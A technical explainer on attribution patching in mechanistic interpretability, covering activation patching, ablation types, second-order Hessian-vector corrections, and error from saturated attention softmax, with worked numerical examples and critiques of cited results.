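# Sources of error in first-order approximations of component ablations

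## Ablating a component and estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The direct way to measure a part's contribution is to overwrite its value while the network runs and see how far the output moves. A large language model has far too many parts to test each one this way. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one calculation of the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each internal value, and assumes that the output changes in a straight line with each value. Real networks are not linear, so the estimate has an error, which is sometimes large enough that the method misses an important part completely.

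### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. In each layer, the model's components read this vector and add their outputs to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components.

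Attention heads move information between positions. For each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all three of them linear functions of the residual stream there. It compares the query q at the current position with the key kᵢ at every position up to that one, and turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax:

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head takes the weighted average of the values, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head attends to, and the values what it copies from them.

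The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). It expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear activation function, and maps the result back to the original size. A neuron is one entry of the longer list after the activation function, which is how *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the word.

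Layer normalization rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before it enters a component. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method under that name, lists five nonlinear operations in a transformer: the attention softmax, the multiplication of attention weights by values, the neurons' activation functions, layer normalization and the final softmax. The other operations are linear, which is why a linear estimate might work.

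### The John and Mary sentence

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced to study GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because the right name there must have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

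A single number of this kind, read from the output to stand for the behaviour under study, is the metric M.

To find the components that track who gave the bag, we need a second prompt that differs in that fact and little else. Nanda's second prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. Both have the same length and grammar, so components that detect English, or detect that a name should come next, behave much the same on both and mostly cancel out in the comparison. The metric is logit(Mary) − logit(John) for both prompts, and it is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

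In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways to corrupt a prompt, swapping a name and adding random noise to the name's embedding. The two methods identified different attention heads on IOI. They recommend swapping the name, based on tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into internal states it does not normally enter.

### Ablation and activation patching

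Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the number or vector it produces on a given run, and measuring how the output changes. In zero ablation, the replacement is zero. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the attention heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount when zeroed, and for 4 of them the score went up.

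Zero is an arbitrary value, though. Later components may depend on a head's usual output as a constant offset, so zeroing the head may disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) still offers it for cases where no contrasting prompt exists, with a warning that it takes the model outside its normal range.

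Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. An average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which helps the model solve the task.

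Resample ablation replaces a component's value with one the model actually produced on another prompt. It is a form of activation patching, which takes a component's activation from one run, inserts it into another, recomputes everything downstream and measures the change in the metric. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. The first processes the clean prompt and stores the activations. The second processes the corrupted prompt. The third processes the corrupted prompt again with one stored activation in place of the original, and must be repeated for every component of interest.

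For example, when Nanda patched the residual stream in GPT-2 small, in early layers the clean activation restored the clean answer only at the position of the second "John". The effect shifted around layers 7 and 8, and after that only patching the final position restored the answer. Heads in those two layers move the information about which name occurs twice from the second "John" to the final position.

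### Base run and source run

The activation can travel in either direction, and the literature has more than one name for each.

| | Clean into corrupted | Corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|
| Other names | denoising, causal tracing | noising, resample ablation |
| Base run (receives the activation) | corrupted prompt | clean prompt |
| Source run (supplies the activation) | clean prompt | corrupted prompt |
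| A large effect suggests that the component is | sufficient to restore the behaviour | necessary to keep it |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) pairs the two directions with sufficiency and necessity. They can give different results for the same component. Suppose that either of two heads, A or B, can supply the answer on its own. Patching a corrupted value into A changes nothing, since B still works, while patching a clean value into A restores the answer. If the model instead needs both heads, corrupting A ruins the answer, and restoring A alone does not bring it back.

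The linear estimate works the same way in both directions, so "base run" and "source run" are safer names than "clean run" and "corrupted run". Nanda's post uses the corrupted prompt as the base run, while *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, uses the clean prompt. The clean and corrupted terms therefore swap places in their formulas, though the method is the same.

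### The linear estimate

Write a for the component's activation in the base run and a + δ for its activation in the source run, so that δ is the difference between them. With everything upstream left as it was, the metric depends only on this one activation, and the true effect of patching is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Ablations fit the same form. Zero ablation has δ = −a, and mean ablation has δ equal to the mean minus a.

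Computing M(a + δ) exactly takes a fresh run of the model. A Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + terms of second and higher order in δ,

where the gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the metric rises with each coordinate of the activation. Dropping the higher terms and subtracting M(a) leaves the attribution patching estimate:

g = ∇M(a)·δ.

The error, E = Δ − g, consists of the terms the expansion dropped. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of it to the second-order term.

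Take an activation with two coordinates, a gradient of (2, 1) and a difference δ = (0.5, −0.2). Then

g = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

Suppose a real patching run gives Δ = 0.6. The estimate of 0.8 is then a third too high, and the error, Δ minus the estimate, is −0.2. The function M(x, y) = 2x + y − 0.8x², with the base activation at (0, 0), behaves like this. Its slope in x falls from 2 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.5, but the estimate uses a slope of 2 throughout.

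g is a sum to which the first coordinate contributes 1.0 and the second −0.2. Likewise, the estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads. Nanda notes that this doesn't hold for heads in different layers, because the earlier head's output feeds into the later one. Even within a layer, the true effects of ablating each head may not add up to the effect of ablating them all together.

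### What the estimate saves

The saving comes from backpropagation, which starts at the metric M and works backwards with the chain rule, computing the gradient at each layer from the gradient at the layer after it. Because M is a single number, one pass back to the embeddings gives the derivative of M with respect to every activation in the model.

The procedure takes a forward pass on the source prompt, a forward pass on the base prompt, and a backward pass from the metric on the base run. Each component's estimate is then a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum over stored numbers, which takes very little compute by comparison.

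Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a separate node, so the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching them all for one pair of prompts would take a month, even at a thousand forward passes per second.

Nanda works through a smaller case. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of roughly four forward passes, a speedup of about 30,000 times. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then patch individual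 positions only for the heads that matter.

The estimate may not be worth computing when the components are large and few. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so ablating each one exactly takes only 144 short runs. Kramár and colleagues likewise say that their method offers no benefit when patching large components on short prompts. A gradient is more useful when the components are small and numerous and the prompts are long. It is also more useful with many prompt pairs, which guard against a result that may be an accident of one pair's wording, because exact patching must repeat all its runs for each pair. When Kramár and colleagues average over pairs, they first take the absolute value of g on each pair so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel.

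### Origins in pruning

The formula predates its use in interpretability. Pruning means removing parts of a network to make it smaller and faster, and it also depends on knowing which parts matter. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) pruned feature maps, the output channels of an image network's convolutional layers. For their "oracle", they removed each map in turn and recorded the change in the loss C, the quantity that training minimises. The network VGG-16 has 4,224 such maps, so a full round of the oracle takes a lot of computation, and pruning requires many rounds.

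As a substitute, they multiplied each activation h by the gradient of the loss and took the absolute value, |∂C/∂h · h|, which is |g| for zero ablation. They neglected the rest of the expansion mainly because it requires so much computation, and partly because they expected the ReLU activation function to keep second-order terms small. On a VGG-16 adapted to recognise bird species, the ranking across all layers had a correlation of 0.73 with the oracle's when they rescaled the scores within each layer, but only 0.14 without rescaling.

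An earlier pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, did the reverse. It kept the second-order term and treated the first-order term as zero, on the grounds that training drives the gradient of the loss towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the first-order term averages out over examples but does not vanish on each one, so its average absolute value remains informative. The reason for dropping the first-order term applies less to a logit difference on one prompt, because training never minimised that quantity.

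Michel and colleagues used the same score to prune attention heads, removing up to 20% of the heads from their translation model and 40% from the language model BERT without a noticeable loss in performance. Surprisingly, pruning in the order of this score worked better than pruning in the order of the measured single-head effects. This supports using the score for pruning, but it is weak evidence that the score accurately estimates the effect of removing one head. Pruning removes many heads together, and a score can be useful for that without matching the single-head effects.

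Nanda's post replaced the zero with the component's activation on a matched prompt. The result estimates the component's effect on a specific difference between the prompts, such as who gave the bag, whereas the pruning score estimated how useful a part was in general. Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, to be followed by actual patching of the highest-scoring components.

### Why a missed component costs more than a false alarm

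Kramár and colleagues call that follow-up verification. They sort the components by |g| and run activation patching down the list, starting from the largest estimate. A false positive, which is a component with a large estimate but a small true effect, takes one forward pass to detect and rule out. A false negative has a large true effect but a small estimate, so it is far down the list, where nobody tests it.

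Suppose a model has a million components and a researcher verifies the top 1,000. If 300 of them are unimportant, the researcher has wasted 300 passes. If an important component ranks 400,000th, reaching it takes 400,000 passes, and the researcher can't tell from the first 1,000 results that it is missing. To rule out such a case by patching alone, the researcher would have to patch every component, which the estimate is meant to avoid.

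By this standard, the estimate of 0.8 for a true effect of 0.6 does no harm, because the component ranks only a little too high and verification corrects the number. An estimate of 0.01 would probably rank the same component too low to be verified. Kramár and colleagues therefore compare methods by how well they rank components, not by how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones.

All of this assumes that someone verifies the estimates. A researcher who reports unverified estimates as findings, or uses them in an automated search, has no protection against false positives either.

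When δ is close to zero, the estimate is small, but the true effect is usually small as well, so false negatives mostly occur when δ is sizeable. In these cases, either the gradient at the base run is nearly zero although the metric changes further along the way to a + δ, or positive and negative contributions to g almost cancel while the true ones do not. Kramár and colleagues found both in the Pythia family of language models.

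## The error as curvature along the intervention

The error of attribution patching depends on how much the metric's slope changes between the base and source activations. Curvature is the rate of that change, so the metric's second derivatives can be used to estimate the error and sometimes to correct it.

### The second-order term and the remainder

We can treat the intervention as a straight path from a to a + δ, with t running from 0 at the base activation to 1 at the source activation. The metric along this path, M(a + tδ), is a function of the single number t, even if the activation has thousands of coordinates. Its slope at t = 0 is g, and its average slope over the path is the true effect Δ. The error E = Δ − g is therefore the average slope minus the starting slope.

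A Taylor expansion splits this difference into two parts:

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. Multiplying H by δ on both sides gives a single number, the curvature along the path at its starting point. The factor of ½ arises because the slope changes gradually. If the slope rises steadily by 4 between t = 0 and t = 1, its average is 2 above its starting value.

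In the earlier example, M(x, y) = 2x + y − 0.8x² with δ = (0.5, −0.2), the only nonzero second derivative is ∂²M/∂x² = −1.6. So δᵀHδ = −1.6 × 0.5² = −0.4. Half of that, −0.2, is the entire error, because M is quadratic and has no higher-order terms.

The remainder Φ(δ) comes from changes in the curvature itself. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write it as an exact integral. With c(t) for the curvature of the metric at point t on the path,

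Φ(δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)[c(t) − c(0)] dt

The weight 1 − t is largest near the start, because an early change in curvature affects the slope over the rest of the path. *When Attribution Patching Lies* bounds the remainder's size. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit distance along the path, then |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

So halving δ halves the estimate g, cuts the second-order term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. For a small enough δ, the linear estimate is accurate and most of its error is the second-order term. But the two prompts fix the size of δ, and it may not be small enough.

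Two other analyses find a similar dependence on the size of the intervention. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that even exact activation patching mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement, and are negligible where the model is nearly affine (linear plus a constant) between them. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) shows that when an attention head's weights are edited, the second-order part of the head's interaction with the MLP in its layer is at most a constant times the squared size of the edit.

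The constants are the weak point of such limits. Khemais notes that attention has no global limit on how sharply its output responds to its input, so any constant must come from the activations of a particular run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates L₃ by computing Hδ at the start, middle and end of the path. The resulting limit held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points along one direction can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, so the violations are consistent with the theorem, but a limit computed this way is not guaranteed to hold, particularly in GPT-2's first layer, where most of the violations occurred.

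### Adding the second-order term

The obvious correction is to add ½ δᵀHδ to g. Writing out H would take a lot of computation because it has 589,824 entries for just one position of GPT-2 small's residual stream, which has 768 coordinates. The correction only requires Hδ, which a Hessian-vector product (HVP) computes without forming H.

The first backward pass computes the gradient ∇M(a) as usual, but keeps a record of the calculation. Multiplying the gradient by δ gives g. A second backward pass, from g to the activation with δ held fixed, then gives Hδ. The corrected estimate is

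g + ½ δ·(Hδ)

and its error is the remainder Φ(δ).

Adding the second-order term can make the estimate worse. Take a metric that follows M(t) = t − 2t² + 1.5t³ along the path. The true effect is M(1) − M(0) = 0.5. The slope at the start is 1, so the first-order estimate is 1, with an error of −0.5. The second derivative at the start is −4, so the second-order term is −2 and the corrected estimate is 1 − 2 = −1. This estimate has the wrong sign, and its error of 1.5 is three times as large in magnitude. The curve bends down sharply at first and then back up, but the correction applies the initial curvature to the whole path.

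The correction increases the error when the remainder has the opposite sign to the second-order term and is more than half its size. In the example, the second-order term is −2 and the remainder is 1.5.

The multi-step version divides the path into K equal parts and computes a new gradient and a new HVP at the start of each. With two steps, the first runs from t = 0 to 0.5 and contributes

0.5 × 1 + ½ × (−4) × 0.5² = 0.

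At t = 0.5 the slope is 0.125 and the second derivative is 0.5, so the second step contributes

0.5 × 0.125 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125.

The total is 0.125, which leaves an error of 0.375, a quarter of the one-step error.

| Estimate | Value | Error (true effect 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second order, one step | −1 | 1.5 |
| Second order, two steps | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Second order, five steps | 0.44 | 0.06 |

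The errors fall as 1/K² because each of the K steps covers 1/K of the distance, which makes its cubic remainder 1/K³ as large. By the same reasoning, the error for a general metric is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). The number of backward passes rises in proportion to K, from two for one step to ten for five.

One step also fails if the metric is flat near the base activation and changes only further along the path. The slope and curvature are then both near zero at the start, so the correction adds almost nothing to an estimate that is already too small.

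### How much error the correction removes

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tests the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The tasks are IOI, factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The prompts in each IOI pair differ by a swapped name. For the other two tasks, the corrupted prompt has a random token in the third position. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token.

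The main score is the top-5 relative error. It takes the five components with the largest true effects, averages the absolute errors of their estimates and divides by the range of the true effects. These are some of the results for attention heads, in per cent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
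| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

The Pythia result on IOI looks like the cubic example. The error more than doubles with one step and falls slightly below its starting value with five. On GPT-2 and Llama, the error on the same task falls a great deal.

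The paper's text claims that a single step reduces top-5 error on attention heads by much more, 72–90%. Only one of its fourteen combinations of model and task, Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, has its error fall that much (from 7.41% to 0.62%). The error rises in one combination and falls by between 4% and 62% in the other twelve.

The appendix shows that the 72–90% figures are medians over all heads, not averages over the five most important ones. The median error across heads falls from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most heads matter little for any one task, so the median describes a head that a researcher would probably ignore. The top-5 error is more useful to someone looking for the important components.

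The correction also reduces the median error for other kinds of ablation. On GPT-2 IOI, one HVP step reduced it from 13.2% to 2.2% for zero ablation and from 4.9% to 0.9% for resample ablation.

Head 11 in layer 4, part of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, shows how the correction can help with a false negative. Its true effect of 0.765 ranks 7th among the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174, which ranked it 27th. One HVP step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so a researcher verifying the top 15 would then find it. However, the second-order term made up only about 40% of the error on this head.

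The factual-completion results are harder to explain because taking five steps hardly reduces the error. If curvature were the only source of error, smaller steps would bring the estimate close to the true effect. The paper also tests integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points on the path and should also approach the true effect as the number of points grows. With ten points, its error is 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B and 63.91% on Pythia-410M, compared with 40.66% and 64.41% for five-step HVP.

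Two different approximations therefore leave almost exactly the same large error. The gradient calculation and the reference patching runs probably performed slightly different interventions. If both approximations had instead missed a very sharp bend in the metric, their errors would be unlikely to agree so closely. The IOI results for Pythia-410M also suggest a mismatch between the interventions, since the error of integrated gradients stays near 18% even with 35 points. Whatever the cause, second derivatives can't remove this part of the error, which is most of the total on factual completion.

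### What the correction costs

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that a one-step correction takes about three times as long as attribution patching. For all the components on one prompt, the time rose from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds in GPT-2 small and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds in Pythia-2.8B. These times depend on using a single Hessian-vector product for every component at once, and computing a separate one for each component would take longer.

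Suppose the metric is the product of two components' activations, M = xy, with both activations 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Patching either one alone leaves the product at zero, so both true effects are zero. The second derivatives in x alone and y alone are zero, but the mixed derivative is 1. A single HVP along the change in both activations includes the mixed derivative and gives each component a correction of 0.5. Each component needs its own HVP to get the correct value of zero.

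These mixed terms are large in real models. Zhang and colleagues measured them for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI, combining each head's mixed terms as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the median head, this combined value was 5.8 times the head's own curvature when they considered 32 heads, and 77 times when they considered all 1,152. Mixed terms of opposite sign may partly cancel in a shared HVP, but this is not guaranteed.

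Computing a separate HVP for each component gives the right second-order term but loses the speed advantage over exact patching. Each HVP takes one forward pass and two backward passes and gives only an approximation, while an exact patch takes a single forward pass. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per HVP and 0.009 seconds per exact patch on Qwen3-8B, so one HVP took about as long as 15 exact patches. Part of the gap arose because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the HVPs one at a time.

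They also timed the methods on single MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. The HVP methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. The error here is the sum of absolute errors over all neurons, divided by the sum of absolute true effects. On IOI the results were:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| HVP on 256 neurons, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
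| HVP on 256 neurons, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. On two other tasks, exact patching took 53 and 69 seconds, while the five-step correction still took about 169. A better implementation would narrow the gap, but an isolated Hessian-vector product would still need more computation than the forward pass it replaces.

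*When Attribution Patching Lies* does not make clear which kind of HVP produced its Llama results. It counts ten backward passes per head for five-step HVP, the same as for integrated gradients with ten points. Yet it rules out integrated gradients on Llama, at about 25 GPU-days per task, while reporting five-step HVP results for the same model. A shared HVP would explain the difference in compute, but it would also introduce the mixed terms, which would make errors as low as 3.54% surprising. A researcher who wants accurate effects for individual components is safer using exact patching on a short list. The second-order term is more useful for understanding where the error comes from.

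### Whether the curvature lies downstream

The central claim of *When Attribution Patching Lies* is that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. If so, methods that repair one nonlinear function at a time would miss most of the error.

The argument is mainly about MLP neurons. Write z for the number that enters a neuron's activation function f, and D for everything the model computes from the neuron's output to the metric, so that M = D(f(z)). The chain rule gives

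d²M/dz² = D″ · f′(z)² + D′ · f″(z)

where D′ and D″ are the first and second derivatives of D at the neuron's output. The first term is the curvature of the downstream network. The second is the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, multiplied by the downstream slope.

By definition, the second-order error depends on the whole computation from the patched activation to the metric, as both terms in the formula show.

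It then observes that most downstream operations are linear or nearly so, and concludes that little of the overall curvature comes from f″. Near-linearity implies the opposite. If the downstream network were exactly linear, D″ would be zero and the formula would reduce to D′ · f″(z), so all the curvature would come from the neuron. Linear operations add no curvature, but they do carry forward the curvature of their input, scaled by a constant.

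The next premise, that interactions across layers add curvature that f″ does not include, is correct because real networks have a nonzero D″. The question is how much D″ contributes compared with the neuron.

The paper's main evidence on size comes from three models, in which the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature |f″(z)|. The correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using ½ f″(z)δ² as the correction left errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

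This comparison omits the downstream slope, D′. The neuron contributes D′ · f″(z) to the curvature of the metric, so two neurons with f″(z) = 0.8 and downstream slopes of 0.01 and 1 contribute 0.008 and 0.8. Downstream slopes vary in this way from neuron to neuron, so the ratio could be large and the correlation low even in a network with no downstream curvature. A fair local correction would be ½ D′ · f″(z)δ², and the ordinary backward pass already computes D′.

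The paper's appendix contains a better test. A researcher can patch a neuron before or after its activation function, and the true effect is the same either way, because setting z to its source value also sets f(z) to its source value. The estimates differ because the gradient at z treats both f and D as linear, while the gradient at f(z) treats only D as linear. If the downstream network caused most of the error, the two estimates would have similar errors.

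In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. In Pythia-410M, it was 35.2% and 4.3%. One HVP step reduced the error before the activation function by more than half in both models, but reduced the error after it by only 2% and 7%. So for neurons in these models, most of the error comes from the activation function.

Results for the last layer of Pythia-410M support this. Almost nothing follows a neuron there except the final layer normalization and the unembedding. When the metric was the raw logit, which also excludes the final softmax, the error before the activation function was still 33.3%. That is close to the 35.2% for neurons throughout the model, most of which have far more of the network after them.

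The claim holds up better for attention heads. The experiments patch a head's output, and only a linear map lies between this output and the residual stream, so any curvature must come from later parts of the model.

Even so, much of the error may come from the attention softmax. The paper compares HVP with AtP\*, the refined form of attribution patching from Kramár and colleagues, and with GIM, another method that changes how gradients pass through the attention softmax. In Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error on head outputs from 4.4% to 2.9%, GIM to 2.6% and HVP to 1.0%. A head's own softmax comes before its output, so AtP\* and GIM must have reduced this error by changing the gradient through later heads. On the most important heads, however, GIM raised the top-5 error in twelve of the thirteen combinations tested.

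When the patched activation is a query or a key instead, the head's own softmax comes directly after it and can distort the estimate in the same way a neuron's activation function can.

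## Saturated attention and activation functions

A function saturates where it is nearly flat and its gradient is close to zero. The attention softmax and the activation functions of MLP neurons have such regions. If a component feeds directly into one of these functions and its base activation lies in a flat region, the estimate g is close to zero, even if substituting the source activation would change the output a lot. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by computing the nonlinear function exactly and using the gradient only for the part of the model that follows it.

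### Attention to a single key

Take one query and change only the key at position i. Write sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d for the score of position j. The softmax gives position i the weight

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + C)

where C is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all the other positions, which stays fixed. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(sᵢ) gives

αᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), with x = sᵢ − log C.

This function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Here x is the score of position i relative to all the others, and at x = 0 the position gets half of the head's attention. The sigmoid's slope is αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), which is 0.25 at x = 0 and approaches zero as the weight αᵢ approaches 0 or 1.

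Suppose patching the key moves x from −6 to +2. The weight rises by 0.878, from near zero to 0.881. The slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so over a distance of 8 the gradient predicts a rise of 0.020, about 45 times too small. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.098, still far too low, because the curvature at −6 is about as small as the slope.

| Move in x | True change in weight | Gradient | With second-order term |
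|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to +2 | 0.878 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| +2 to −6 | −0.878 | −0.840 | −3.399 |
| +8 to 0 | −0.500 | −0.003 | −0.013 |
| 0 to +8 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The gradient at +2 predicts the effect of moving back to −6 almost correctly. This is partly luck, because the slope at +2 (0.105) is close to the average slope over the path (0.110). Adding the second-order term makes the estimate much worse, giving a predicted change of −3.4 in a weight that can't change by more than 1.

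When the input starts at 0, where the curve is steepest, the gradient estimate is four times the true change. The second-order term doesn't correct this because a sigmoid has zero curvature at its midpoint. The two underestimates in the table are more harmful than this overestimate because they can become false negatives.

Dividing the path into several steps helps. With five steps, the second-order method predicts 0.920 for the move from −6 to +2, but this takes ten backward passes.

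### How far a score must move

The number x is also the log odds of the weight, log(α/(1 − α)). Patching a key therefore adds the change in its score, Δs, to the log odds:

log(α′/(1 − α′)) = log(α/(1 − α)) + Δs

where α′ is the new weight. Kramár and colleagues use this identity to compute their correction quickly. It also gives the score change that a position with little attention needs to become important. To reach a weight of one half, its log odds must rise to zero, so the score must rise by log((1 − α)/α). For small α this is about log(1/α).

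Raising an attention weight to 0.5 requires increasing its pre-softmax score by 4.6 if the weight starts at 0.01, and by 6.9 if it starts at 0.001. The required increase grows slowly as the starting weight shrinks, but the slope falls in proportion to the weight, so the first-order estimate becomes less accurate. For the weight that starts at 0.01, the gradient predicts a change of 0.045, which is 11 times smaller than the true change of 0.49. For the weight that starts at 0.001, it predicts a change of 0.007, which is 72 times smaller than the true change of 0.499.

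Long prompts are more prone to this problem. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,024 positions gives each one a weight of about 0.001. Attribution patching also saves the most computation on long prompts.

Serious false negatives require both a small attention weight and a large change in score. If the score of a position with weight 0.001 rises by only 1, its weight becomes 0.0027. The gradient underestimates this change too, but the change is probably too small to matter.

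Real attention weights need not be saturated either. *When Attribution Patching Lies* shows the attention patterns of GPT-2 small on one IOI prompt. At the last position, head 9 in layer 9 gives 85% of its attention to the correct name, and head 7 in layer 10 gives it 74%. The slope at 0.85 is about 0.13, half the maximum. If patching a key lowered that weight to 0.01, the gradient would predict a change of −0.81, close to the true −0.84. If patching raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.85, the gradient would predict a change of only 0.06. So the accuracy of a key's estimate can depend heavily on which prompt is the base run.

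### Recomputing the attention weights

The correction from Kramár and colleagues, which is part of AtP\*, applies to queries and keys. For a query, it begins with a forward pass on the source prompt, which supplies the source query q′. A forward pass on the base prompt supplies the keys kⱼ and the weights αⱼ. Combining the source query with the base keys gives the weights that a real patching run would produce:

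α′ⱼ = exp(q′·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q′·kₘ/√d)

The weights from the source run would be wrong here, because the keys in that run have changed too.

A backward pass on the base run then gives ∂M/∂αⱼ, the gradient of the metric with respect to each attention weight. The corrected estimate multiplies the exact change in each weight by this gradient:

g_Q = Σⱼ (α′ⱼ − αⱼ) · ∂M/∂αⱼ

The ordinary estimate multiplies q′ − q by the gradient at the query, which passes backward through the softmax. A saturated softmax multiplies that gradient by nearly zero. The corrected estimate avoids this by using the gradient from just after the softmax.

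Suppose that a change in the query moves one position from x = −6 to x = +2, that each unit of weight on this position raises the metric by 3, and that the other positions contribute nothing. If x changes at a constant rate as the query changes, as it does when only this position's score changes, the ordinary estimate is 3 × 0.020 = 0.06. The corrected estimate is 3 × 0.878 = 2.63.

Keys are more complicated because the queries at all later positions, as well as the one at the key's own position, use the same key. Patching the key at position t therefore changes the attention weights of many queries. The correction adds up their contributions:

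g_K = Σₙ Σⱼ (α′ₙⱼ − αₙⱼ) · ∂M/∂αₙⱼ

Here n runs over the queries that can attend to position t, and αₙⱼ is the attention weight from query n to position j. A prompt of T tokens has T keys to patch, each key affects up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights, so computing every new weight directly takes O(T³) operations.

### From T³ to T² operations

The computation can be much shorter because a key patch changes only one score per query. When the weight at position t rises, the other weights shrink, but their proportions to each other stay the same. The change in the whole list of weights for query n is therefore

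α′ₙ − αₙ = c · (eₜ − αₙ), with c = (α′ₙₜ − αₙₜ) / (1 − αₙₜ)

where eₜ is a list with 1 at position t and 0 everywhere else.

For example, suppose a query has attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a patch raises the third to 0.6. Then c = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the weights change by −0.25, −0.15 and +0.4. The new weights are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6, and the first two are still in the ratio 5 to 3.

Putting this into the formula for g_K reduces the inner sum to

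c · (γₜ − b), with b = Σⱼ αₙⱼγⱼ

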